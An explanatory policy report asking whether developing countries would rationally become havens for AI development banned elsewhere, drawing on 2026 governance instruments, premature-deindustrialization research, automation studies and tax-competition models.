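# Would developing countries rationally defect from international AI safety rules?

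## What the international rules on AI are, and what breaking them would mean

Since 2023 governments have been writing international rules for artificial intelligence, but the rules are weak so far. Many people who work on AI safety hope for stronger ones, such as a treaty that bans training frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) without safeguards. Some of them fear that poorer countries would stay out of such a treaty, or cheat on it, for money.

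The fear of defection starts from economics. Most countries that grew rich did so by moving workers off farms and into factories. If machines take over factory work before the poorest countries have made that move, those countries lose the best-tested way to grow rich, and their governments will look for something else to sell. Every sovereign state can at least make its own laws, so a government could charge companies for permission to do on its territory what other countries forbid. Economists would call the fee a rent, meaning income from selling something that others can't or won't offer. A state that attracted AI companies this way would be an AI haven, similar to a tax haven.

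A single country that lets AI developers avoid the rules might be enough to undo every other country's caution. If a badly controlled AI system can do damage anywhere with an internet connection, everyone's safety depends on the least careful country, which is known as a weakest-link problem. The host country would collect the whole fee for hosting but bear only a small part of the risk. The rest of the risk would be an externality, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in the deal.

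Whether it would be rational for developing countries to defect depends on what rules there are to defect from. As of December 2026, no binding worldwide treaty on advanced AI exists, so no country, rich or poor, has yet had to choose whether to break one. States' current behavior shows how they act when the rules require little, which is weak evidence that they would either comply with a strict treaty or defect from it. A government that signs everything now may be doing so because signing places no burden on it, and one that advertises light regulation now is breaking no promise.

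### The rules as they stand in December 2026

Only two of the instruments below carry real penalties, and neither of those is a treaty.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Binding in law? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members | No | None |
| Summit declarations, from Bletchley Park (2023) onwards | Governments that signed | No | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it | Yes, once in force | None beyond scrutiny by the other parties |
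| EU AI Act (2024) | Firms that serve the EU market, wherever they sit | Yes | Fines; removal from the market |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | The two governments | No | None |
| US export controls on AI chips | Suppliers of advanced chips, and overseas data centres that use them | Yes, under US law | Fines, prosecution, loss of supply |

Of the international bodies working on AI, the UN has the widest membership. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution adopted that August, set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The Assembly appointed the panel's forty members, with the United States voting against. They serve in a personal capacity and produce one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel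 may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The Dialogue lasts at most two days and ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. The resolution has no compliance provisions because it places no obligations on states.

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* site. More than 4,200 people came, from nearly 170 states. The panel presented a preliminary report there, and its main warning, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), was that safeguards are failing to keep up with what AI can do. Governments mostly talked about other subjects. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a review of the national statements by Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew and two co-authors for the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: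 Talk!, reports that the one theme running through them was universal access to AI. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, did not mention human rights. Few statements said much about where states might deal with AI as a risk to peace or security. So in July the poorer countries were chiefly asking for access to AI rather than bargaining over what to forbid.

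There is a slim chance that this process will lead to firmer rules. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs have a mandate to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Those would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The Assembly may also decide in that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

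The summit declarations are older and have even less institutional backing. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Paris, in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration and faced no penalty. The open defections so far have therefore come from rich countries rather than developing ones.

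The only treaty on the list is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It was produced by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe may join. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, and it binds only states that ratify it, not those that have only signed. Parties must keep public bodies' use of AI consistent with human rights and democratic procedure. For private companies, each party may either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take other measures to the same end. The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss and recommend but cannot impose fines. The treaty sets no limit on how powerful a model a company may train, so a country could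 probably host a reckless training run without breaking it.

The EU AI Act is enforceable, and complying with it is a condition of selling in the European market. It applies to companies based on where their customers are. A firm in Nairobi or San Francisco that puts an AI system on the European market must obey it, and so must a foreign firm whose system produces output for use in the EU. Makers of the largest general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can fine the maker of such a model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the model off the market.

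The Act punishes companies, not states, so Kenya or Paraguay cannot break it. A developer gains nothing by moving a training run to a permissive country if it plans to sell the model in Europe, but the Act does not cover a model that is trained abroad and never offered to Europeans.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Any strict worldwide regime would need to include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, which began cautious talks on AI in 2026. Their officials held a first dialogue in September, during the eighth round of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their announcements match almost word for word, except that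 the American one has "Super Intelligence (SI)" wherever the Chinese one has "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, whatever its capability, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it. More importantly, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could find no definition of the incidents that would call for using the channel and no account of what each side would have to tell the other.

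Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House both said the next exchange was due in November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to swap methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports his promise that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. After Shenzhen, Bessent instead said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is a spoken understanding about military AI, which the UN bodies are not allowed to address. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

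None of this suggests that a treaty is coming soon. On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed regulation that would "control and stifle" the technology and would not let it happen. Reports differ on an important word, with Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) describing the regulation he opposed as "globalist" and the headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describing it as "robust". Either way, the United States seems unlikely to propose strict worldwide rules under this president. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, describes the obstacle in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She says the American and Chinese governments both want to avoid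 a catastrophe, but both have said they mean to compete through AI.

The rule a would-be haven is most likely to run into comes from the competition between the US and China. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to cover data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese customers. These controls are meant to hold China back and have little to do with safety. But a country that wants to host large AI projects needs advanced chips, and those chips come with American conditions.

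### Three ways to defect

Treaties bind only the states that consent to them, so a country breaks no law by declining to join one, and other governments can see that it has not joined.

A country can also join and later leave. Most treaties let members withdraw after giving notice, and the other members then have some months to plead with the country to stay, pay it or threaten it.

Joining without enforcing is harder to deal with. The government signs, accepts the benefits of membership, and then sends no inspectors. This can look like compliance from abroad for years, and it doesn't require bad faith. Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the Geneva meeting that countries of the global South generally lack the capacity to assess AI systems, audit their security and set standards (王 and 陈 2026, *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). Song went on to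 praise China's own programme for filling this gap, so he was partly advertising, but the gap is real. A ministry that has no one able to audit a model and a ministry that is paid not to audit it will both have no audit on file. They need very different remedies, because trained staff and equipment would fix the first problem but do nothing for the second.

### What a haven could host

"Hosting AI" covers very different activities. Companies might move any of them abroad to escape rules at home, a practice called regulatory arbitrage, but each activity would require different things from the host country.

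Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. It runs for weeks or months in one or a few places and uses roughly as much power as a city. Very few companies do it, and it is difficult to hide.

Running a finished model for users also takes chips, but an operator can split the work among many smaller sites and serve customers on another continent. A haven for running models would matter if other countries banned a particular model or its sale to particular people.

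Another way to break the rules is to release or use risky applications, for example by publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, or by offering an unlicensed AI doctor, a fake-video service or an automated lender. This may need almost no local hardware. A company registration, a permissive law and an internet connection could be enough.

The danger doesn't grow in proportion to the hardware. An unlicensed AI doctor that treats only local patients mostly harms people in the host country, so that country has its own reasons to regulate it. Published model weights spread worldwide within hours, whichever country they are released from, and nobody can recall them. The weakest-link worry applies to training models that might escape control and to releasing dangerous weights. It applies to running models only when they can do harm at a distance, as with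 automated hacking. It doesn't apply to much of what people loosely call lax AI law.

### Which countries, and rational for whom

In this report, a developing country is one that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. The Bank's July 2025 classification set the upper limit at $13,935 of national income per person. Burundi, with around two hundred dollars, and Brazil, with roughly ten thousand, both fall below it. China was then also below it, by a few hundred dollars, although it is one of the two powers whose consent any treaty would need. The Gulf monarchies, which have the money and energy to build data centres on a large scale, are above it.

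Whether developing countries would defect depends on the country. No one is about to train a frontier model in Burundi, where most households have no electricity, but it could still sell company registrations to AI developers. India and Brazil have more to lose from being shut out because they have large home markets, their own AI firms and a voice in writing the rules. Any of these governments might want cheap access to foreign AI more than it wants to host AI developers.

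"Rational" is slippery as well, because the answer depends on whose interests count and over how long. Suppose a permit for some forbidden AI project earns a country $50 million a year from the start. Suppose also that from the fourth year it costs the country $80 million a year, in lost trade, lost access to other countries' AI and the country's own share of the danger. (The figures are invented.)

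- For the population over twenty years, the permit brings in $1,000 million and costs $1,360 million, a bad bargain. People in urgent need may reasonably care much more about money now, however. If they discount the future at 20% a year, the same permit comes out about $22 million ahead in present value.
- For a government that faces an election at the end of the third year, it is $150 million of revenue and no cost at all.
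- For an official who takes 1% of the fees, it is half a million dollars a year for as long as the permit lasts, whatever happens to the country.

A country can therefore become a haven even when doing so is bad for it, because the officials who approve it don't bear the losses. A government may also turn down a project that would have paid off over decades, because a trade partner's threatened retaliation would be felt before the next election. None of these calculations include harm to foreigners. An extra billion dollars a year of expected damage abroad would not change any of them, unless foreigners found a way to charge the country for the damage or pay it to refrain.

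## Whether automation is closing the manufacturing route to growth

People who worry about AI havens assume that automation is closing off manufacturing as a way for poor countries to grow rich. Growing that way has become harder, but the evidence that automation is the cause is patchy, and most of what economists know about AI so far concerns office work.

### Why factories made poor countries richer

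Someone with little schooling can learn to run a sewing machine within weeks, and usually produces far more value with it than on a small family farm. When millions of people make that move, the country's average output per worker rises even if neither farms nor factories become more productive. *Premature Deindustrialization* (Rodrik 2015) describes formal manufacturing as showing "unconditional convergence", meaning that the further a country's factories lag behind the world's best, the faster their productivity tends to grow, whatever the country's other failings. Exporting also removes the limit of local demand. A garment factory in Dhaka can sell to all of Europe, while a barber on the same street can earn only what people in Dhaka will pay for haircuts.

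South Korea is the usual example of growth through manufacturing. It moved from textiles in the 1960s to heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. Its income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025). Inflation accounts for a good part of that rise, but the real gain was still enormous. Nearly all countries that, like Korea, grew at least 4.5% a year for three decades or more industrialized quickly, according to a note in Rodrik's journal version of *Premature deindustrialization* (2015). The exceptions were small countries rich in natural resources, such as Botswana and Oman, and growth later reversed in many of them.

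Some economists doubt that manufacturing itself drives growth. Alwyn Young has argued that it may look productive because it hires the most capable workers. If so, moving everyone else into factories would help the country much less. Rodrik replies that this wouldn't explain why the factories furthest behind in productivity improve fastest. His reply seems right about growth within factories, but it doesn't show how much a country gains when one more worker moves from farming to manufacturing.

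### Factory jobs now peak earlier and lower

Manufacturing's share of jobs normally rises as a country gets richer and later falls, because factories need fewer workers and people spend more on services. A falling share alone is therefore weak evidence that the manufacturing route to growth is closing. Rodrik tested whether countries now have fewer factory jobs than their income and population would once have predicted, using data on 42 countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s. After 2000, the average country's share was 11.7 percentage points lower than it would have been in the 1950s at the same income and population, and 8.8 points lower than in the 1960s. These gaps are large, since the share in a typical country peaks at only about 20% of jobs. A larger dataset from Asian Development Bank researchers, covering up to 87 countries, shows a similar fall since the 1970s.

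Manufacturing also peaks and begins to decline at a lower income than it did in the countries that industrialized first, a pattern called premature deindustrialization. Britain, Sweden and Italy peaked at around $14,000 per person, in 1990 dollars, while India and many countries in sub-Saharan Africa seem to have peaked at about $700. These figures are rough because Rodrik looked at each country's graph and picked the year when the decline began. When he instead fitted separate curves to the years before and after 1990, countries in the later period peaked at about a third of the earlier income.

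Some poor countries could still grow through manufacturing after 1990. Asian countries as a group kept their factory jobs and raised manufacturing's share of output beyond what their incomes would predict. Latin America lost the most, and Sub-Saharan Africa also did badly, except for Mauritius, a small island that exports a lot of manufactured goods. The successful countries may have crowded out the rest.

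### Why Rodrik blamed trade more than machines

Machines explain much of the loss of factory jobs in rich countries. Productivity rises faster in factories than elsewhere, so goods get cheaper, but people don't buy enough extra goods to keep all the workers busy. That mechanism requires the country's own productivity to push down the price. A small developing country can't do that, because it sells shirts at the world price however many it makes. If its factories become more productive, they become more profitable and hire more people. In Rodrik's model of such a country, manufacturing gains or loses its share of jobs according to whether this sum is positive or negative:

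> growth of productivity in manufacturing − growth of productivity elsewhere + change in the world price of manufactures relative to other goods

Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in factories and 1% elsewhere, while the relative price of manufactures falls by 1% a year. Adding the 2-point gap in productivity growth to the price change gives +1, and factories gain workers. If the price falls by 4% instead, the sum is −2, and factories lose workers even though their productivity is growing three times as fast as in the rest of the economy.

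Since better machines at home should have added factory jobs, Rodrik looked to trade to explain the losses. Many developing countries had built up industries behind tariffs in the 1950s and 1960s, and when they opened their markets they faced both Asian competitors and falling world prices. The pattern of losses fits this. Real manufacturing output held up in countries where manufactured goods made up more than 75% of exports, but lost ground in the others, which also lost more jobs. A later article, *Premature Deindustrialisation in the Developing World* (Rodrik 2017), reports that countries with smaller manufacturing sectors moved further away from manufacturing, as would be expected if world prices fell.

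Automation still affects poor countries. World prices fell partly because factories in rich countries automated, so a country can lose jobs to machines it never bought. Rodrik says such countries "imported" deindustrialization. If AI made factories in China or the United States much cheaper to run, it would hurt poorer countries through the same price term in the sum above.

Rodrik also doubted that the lost factories would come back. Chinese companies were investing in Ethiopia and Rwanda, and he allowed that manufacturing might move from Asia to Africa, but manufacturing's share has rarely risen again after falling. He saw limits to services as a substitute, because exportable ones such as computing and finance mostly employ skilled people, and poor countries have many more unskilled workers looking for jobs. He noted that countries that import most of their manufactures do gain from lower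 prices.

### What American robots did to Mexican jobs

Country averages measure the effect of foreign robots only roughly. The effect can be studied more closely in Mexico, where many factories assemble goods for the United States and exports to the United States were about 30% of GDP in 2015.

Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, compared local labour markets across Mexico between 1990 and 2015. He measured each area's exposure to American automation by combining its export jobs in each industry in 1990 with the number of robots American companies later installed in that industry and how heavily the industry had relied on imports from Mexico. An area full of plants making car parts for Americans would count as highly exposed, unlike one that made food for Mexicans.

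Something else might have driven both trends. American carmakers might have bought robots because their Mexican suppliers were struggling, for example. Faber therefore predicted American robot purchases from purchases in other countries, which problems in Mexico were unlikely to affect.

In a Mexican area with average exposure to American robots, the share of people with jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less than it would have without them. Nationally, that comes to about 270,000 fewer jobs, in a country with roughly 50 million workers by the end of the period. Machine operators with little education, whom factory-led growth is supposed to help, lost the most. Mexican exports fell along with the jobs, which suggests that the work had moved to the United States or had never left it.

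*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) used export records for Mexican municipalities from 2004 to 2014 and found a milder effect. One extra robot per thousand American workers cut the growth of Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. The actual increase in robots was only about half that, so the actual effect was probably nearer 3%. The study found no fall in overall wage employment. The two studies cover different years and measure exposure differently, so they needn't contradict each other, but neither shows a collapse.

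Results outside Mexico vary too. One cross-country study that Faber reviews found that robots in rich countries raised imports from developing countries on average, presumably because factories that produce more also buy more parts. A study of Brazil found that robots abroad reduced manufacturing employment in Brazil. Faber's example of work returning to rich countries is Adidas, which had opened two highly automated shoe factories, in Germany and the United States. They employed about 160 people, where an ordinary Asian plant would have had more than 1,000. But in 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both and use the technology at suppliers in Asia.

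All of this evidence concerns robots from 2015 and earlier, which mostly repeated fixed movements. They took some jobs from Mexico, an industrial exporter that borders the United States. The studies can't show how robots that see and adapt would affect Bangladesh, or whether Ethiopia would have attracted more factories without automation.

### What the 2026 figures on AI measure

The most widely quoted figures come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in high-income ones. It could make workers more productive in another 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, close to the 18.7% in high-income ones.

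The 4.5% figure is low mainly because poor countries have few office jobs. Chatbots can't do factory work such as sewing, so it is almost no evidence about whether the factory route is closing. The World Bank warns, without measuring the effect, that as robots learn complex tasks, cheap labour may count for less, and some countries may find it harder to create jobs by exporting cheaply made goods. It also projected how many jobs AI might affect by 2035, by replacing workers or helping them. If AI reaches another 2.5% of the remaining occupations each year, about 25% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries would be exposed. If it learns physical work and reaches 10% a year, more than half would be. The Bank considers the slower path more likely. Both rates are assumptions, and the difference between them rests largely on a guess about what robots will be able to do.

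For now, the AI boom is giving some developing countries more factory work. Goods used to build AI systems, such as chips, electronics and data-centre equipment, grew from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. The developing world's largest exporters of these goods are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. But those countries already had electronics industries, and a country without one can't easily start exporting these goods.

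*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a study of 135 countries for the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, explains why AI's harm could come before its benefits. Workers whom AI could help often lack the internet connection to use it. In Mali, generative AI could affect only 12% of jobs, and only a tenth of the people in those jobs are online. The jobs AI could take over are mostly clerical, and the people who hold them are usually online already, even in the poorest countries. A bank clerk in Bamako could therefore lose her job to AI before a shopkeeper there could use it to manage stock.

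Clerical jobs are few in poor countries, but they are among the better ones, and in today's rich countries they brought many women into paid work. Gmyrek and colleagues fear that poor countries may skip that stage, a danger they compare to premature deindustrialization. But their survey data also show that workers in poorer countries do less of the analytical work that generative AI is best at, even within the same occupation, so the usual estimates probably exaggerate both its harms and its benefits there.

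### Outsourcing, where AI is already biting

Call centres, back offices and software firms were supposed to offer developing countries a route to growth that did not depend on factories. AI is putting pressure on both the Philippines' outsourced business services, which employ about 1.3 million people, and India's software exporters, which employ millions.

The World Bank cites evidence that generative AI has cut monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20% in the white-collar occupations AI can most easily replace. Hiring slowed more at multinationals and their suppliers than at purely local firms. One large online freelance marketplace reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025. Other studies found no effect, or found that AI raised demand for offshore workers by making them more productive. The Bank calls the evidence mixed, which is fair for the average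 worker, but the evidence looks bad for junior staff doing routine work for foreign clients.

Figures from the past few months show that India's IT industry has stalled but not yet collapsed. The five largest IT companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). That is roughly 1% of their combined workforce. Xpheno, a staffing company, instead found a 3% drop in headcount in 2026 (Mathrubhumi, *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026 as Exits Outpace New Hires*, 2026). Xpheno counted IT and engineering staff, while the five companies' figures cover all employees, so both may be right. Crisil, an Indian ratings agency, expects little growth in revenue or staff this financial year or next, according to *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha, 2026).

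The change in contracts may matter more than the headcount. Clients are demanding steep price cuts, and the big outsourcers increasingly charge for results instead of hours worked, according to Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026). Under the old contracts, Indian firms sold cheap labour by the hour, so a bigger job meant more hiring. A company that charges by result keeps whatever it saves by using AI, so it has less reason to hire graduates.

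Even a healthy outsourcing industry could not have replaced factories, because it hires people who speak good English and have finished school, which most job-seekers in poor countries have not had the chance to do. Its decline would mean a serious loss of foreign earnings and middle-class jobs, but it would not put tens of millions of unskilled people out of work.

### Pessimists and the World Bank

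AI Frontiers makes the pessimistic case that AI will close several routes to development at once. Software that can do a remote worker's whole job would undercut outsourcing. Poor countries couldn't afford to build automated factories, so production would stay with today's manufacturers. Exporters with fewer workers would also train fewer people who later start their own companies. The article cites a prediction that Bangladesh could lose as much as 60% of its garment jobs within 15 years, but acknowledges that there is no concrete evidence yet of AI's impact on manufacturing.

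The World Bank (2026) is far more hopeful. Announcing its report in August, it said AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, and its chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI a "lifeline". The Bank has in mind cheap tools that help nurses screen patients, farmers plan for the weather and small traders manage their stock.

Both forecasts can come true, because they concern different parts of the economy. A country might get better clinics and better harvests while its exports shrink. The Bank's own numbers are also consistent with pessimism about catching up. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing countries and by more in advanced ones, from 1.2% to 3.6%.

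The main disagreement is over how capable AI will become and how soon. The Bank's job figures describe generative AI roughly as it is now, and its growth estimates assume that poor countries keep adopting it as slowly as they do today. AI Frontiers considers systems that could replace remote workers outright, which some experts expect by the end of the 2020s. The Bank has the better evidence for the next few years. But governments are most likely to sign a strict treaty on frontier AI if it becomes powerful enough to frighten them, and AI that powerful would probably also do a great deal of the world's office and factory work. Countries are therefore most likely to face a decision about defecting if the pessimists are right.

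### Would a country without factories sell looser rules?

None of these studies tests the separate political question of whether governments would sell permission for dangerous AI if the manufacturing route to growth closed.

The best reason to expect developing countries to defect is that a country without export factories has less to lose. The hypothetical permit described earlier left the population $360 million worse off over twenty years. If $30 million of its $80 million annual cost from the fourth year on came from factory exports lost to retaliatory tariffs, the same permit would leave a country with no such exports $150 million better off. Garment exporters such as Bangladesh and Vietnam would risk far more than a country that sells little abroad.

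A weaker argument concerns domestic politics. Rodrik suggests that factories helped create trade unions and mass parties, which could bargain with elites and hold them to a deal. Where most people in cities sell small services informally, they organize less easily, and politics depends more on personalities and ethnic loyalties. An official in such a country who wanted to sell a permit for private gain might face less opposition. Rodrik calls his argument speculative.

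There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Governments miss factories mainly for the jobs, and hosting AI for a fee would create almost none, since even a large data centre needs few permanent staff. The World Bank's hopeful path also depends on foreign AI models and on chips that a few countries control. A government counting on those tools for its clinics and farms would risk losing them by hosting a project their suppliers had banned.

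Past behaviour can partly test whether losing factories makes governments readier to sell permissive laws. By the 1990s, Latin America and much of Africa were already losing factory jobs early in their development. If those losses had this effect, the hardest-hit countries should be prominent among those that have since sold other kinds of lax regulation.

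## When hosting risky AI would pay

A government considering a forbidden AI project has to weigh a fee it can count against dangers it can only guess at. For one year of hosting, the calculation is:

> net gain = R − pS − qd − L

Hosting risky AI pays if R − pS − qd − L is positive. R is the income from firms that come because the rules are lax, including permit fees, taxes and local spending. The chance that other countries punish the host is p, and S is what the punishment would cost it. Hosting adds q to the yearly chance of a disaster, and d is the damage a disaster would do to the host's own people. L is the value of the treaty benefits the host gives up, such as cheap access to foreign models.

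Suppose, for illustration, that R is $200 million a year, that nobody punishes the host, and that the host gives up no benefits. Suppose the project also adds a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would kill ten million of the host's people, and that the government values each life at $200,000. The disaster would cause $2 trillion in damage, so the expected loss is $200 million a year, exactly equal to the fee.

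The answer therefore depends on what the government believes about q. If it thinks the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $2 million a year and the project appears to leave a net gain of $198 million. At one in 1,000, the expected loss is $2 billion. There have been no past disasters from which to estimate the chance, and the developer offering the fee will presumably supply a low figure, which a minister could accept without being corrupt or foolish. A one-in-four chance of losing $800 million in trade would also cancel the fee, and that threat is easier to believe because a government can check it against what happened to the last country that broke the rules.

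Since q is only the *added* chance, it also depends on what other governments would do. If the developer would move to another country after a refusal, refusing prevents almost nothing, so q is close to zero however dangerous the project is. Ten governments could all reason this way, and each would be right that its own refusal would make little difference.

The formula, like the earlier permit example, leaves out harm to foreigners. If the same disaster killed all eight billion people, the expected loss at $200,000 a life would be $160 billion a year, 800 times the fee. The host would still count only its own expected loss of $200 million. Other countries could easily afford to pay the host to refuse, but paying one government would give others a reason to threaten to host risky AI.

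The calculation also depends on how a country defects. A country that openly stays out of a treaty gives up L from the start, but others may find it harder to justify punishing it. A country that joins but doesn't enforce the rules keeps the benefits of membership until someone catches it, and only then does losing them become part of S.

### Why small states undercut large ones

Economists have studied a similar temptation in taxation. Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, modelled two neighbouring countries that differ in population. Each government taxes the same good to raise as much revenue as it can, and shoppers cross the border when the tax they save is worth more than the trip. Yaşar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, sets out a version of the model in which, if the good costs the same to make in both countries, the governments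 end up choosing:

> small country's tax = k(1 + 2θ)/3
>
> large country's tax = k(2 + θ)/3

Here k is the cost of a round trip to the border from the far end of either country, and θ is the small country's population divided by the large one's. Say the large country has 10 million people, the small one has 1 million, and k is $30. Then θ is 0.1, the small country charges $12 and the large one charges $21. Saving $9 is worth the trip for the 30% of the large country's people who live nearest the border, so those 3 million people shop abroad. The small country collects $12 from each of 4 million shoppers, or $48 million. If it had matched its neighbour's $21, it would have collected only $21 million.

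The large country could cut its tax to $12 and keep all its shoppers, but it would then collect $120 million instead of the $147 million it gets from the 7 million who stay. A low tax costs the small country little because it has few residents who would get the discount. Similarly, a country with hardly any AI industry or users of its own gives up little by relaxing its rules, while India would be relaxing them for a large home market.

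Kanbur and Keen also found that the small country loses if both countries adopt any common tax rate between the two they would have chosen, but both gain from a minimum tax in that range. In the example, a common tax of $15 would cut the small country's revenue to $15 million. A $15 minimum would raise it to $52.5 million, because the large country would respond by charging $22.50. The large country's revenue would rise too. A would-be haven does best when it is somewhat laxer than everyone else, and it gains whenever the others tighten their rules. R may therefore be negligible under today's weak AI rules but large under a strict treaty.

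In Yaşar's extension of the model, undercutting stops working if production costs are too high in the small country. If the good costs $10 more to make there, the small country's revenue in the example falls from $48 million to about $25 million. Once the gap passes roughly $17, the model has no equilibrium pair of taxes, and with a very large gap the small country's own residents shop abroad. Poor countries would face this handicap with training runs but not with company registrations, which cost little to issue anywhere. Keen and Konrad, in *The theory of international tax competition and coordination*, similarly distinguish competition for productive capital from competition for profits that move only on paper.

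### A billion dollars matters most in a small country

The same haven income is also worth much more per person in a small country. The table shows what $1 billion a year would be worth in countries about the size of Belize, Burundi and Bangladesh. The expected loss assumes a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone in the country, with each life again valued at $200,000.

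| Population | Income per person | Expected yearly loss | Income minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | $2,500 | $8 million | $992 million |
| 14 million | $71 | $280 million | $720 million |
| 170 million | $6 | $3.4 billion | −$2.4 billion |

Earning $1 billion a year from hosting risky AI would bring Bangladesh about $6 a person. Bangladesh would need $425 billion a year to match what $1 billion would give each person in Belize. It is also the kind of country that stands to lose millions of factory jobs to automation, and $6 a person would not make up for them. Automation may push countries towards selling lax rules, but those that lose the most factory jobs are rarely ones that the income could support.

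The size argument is weaker for the very poorest countries. Burundi has 14 million people, but $1 billion would still come to $71 per person, about a third of average income, and would transform the budget. A government also doesn't have to share the money out, so a finance ministry short of dollars for fuel and medicine might want $1 billion badly in a country of any size. But a larger country has more of its own people at risk, so its government has a stronger reason to refuse if it believes in the danger.

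### Whether one haven would undo everyone else's caution

If the likeliest havens are tiny, other countries might be able to ignore them. The usual reply is the weakest-link argument. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) opens with a version of it from the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who wrote that worldwide rules on AI can be no stronger than those of the worst-governed country or company. On that view, a ban in 190 countries would achieve little if one other country allowed the banned activity.

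The argument is too strong if havens attract only some of the projects. Suppose ten developers each run a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 9.6%. If a treaty makes nine of them safe and the tenth escapes to a haven, the risk falls to 1%, which is still alarming but much better. If all ten move, the treaty achieves nothing. Its effect therefore depends on how many capable developers would move, and the number of countries with lax laws is a poor guide to that.

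The term "weakest link" also suggests the wrong motive. The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods, meaning benefits that no country can keep from the others, by what it takes to provide them, and AI Impacts (2016) applied his categories to AI. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem because the disease could spread again from the last infected country. That country also wanted to be rid of smallpox, so it mainly needed vaccine and health workers. Barrett classes nuclear non-proliferation as "mutual restraint", where many states have strong reasons to do what everyone wants the others to avoid. A country paid to host forbidden AI would likewise have a reason to break the rules.

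### What poorer countries could contribute

Abungu and colleagues work with the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI risk. They think governance researchers have focused too much on the United States, China and Europe, and they see several ways countries in the global South could affect whether someone builds a dangerous system.

Some developing countries could host AI training. In 2023 India had 18 state-built supercomputers, the fastest ranked 75th in the world, and a private partnership with Nvidia planned a more powerful system. Foreign firms could also rent space in data centres there or in Brazil, South Africa and South-East Asia. Distance matters less for training a model than for running one, because training needs less constant traffic with users. Abungu and colleagues expect governments eager for investment to offer land and tax breaks.

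Poorer countries also supply workers for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers so that its developer can train it to behave better. A government could make its raters' work conditional on safety rules. This seems the weakest of their routes, since a developer can hire raters elsewhere, and Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may take over the rating. Fine-tuning looks more serious, because a small team can train a model with public weights to be more dangerous, using far less hardware than it takes to build a model from scratch.

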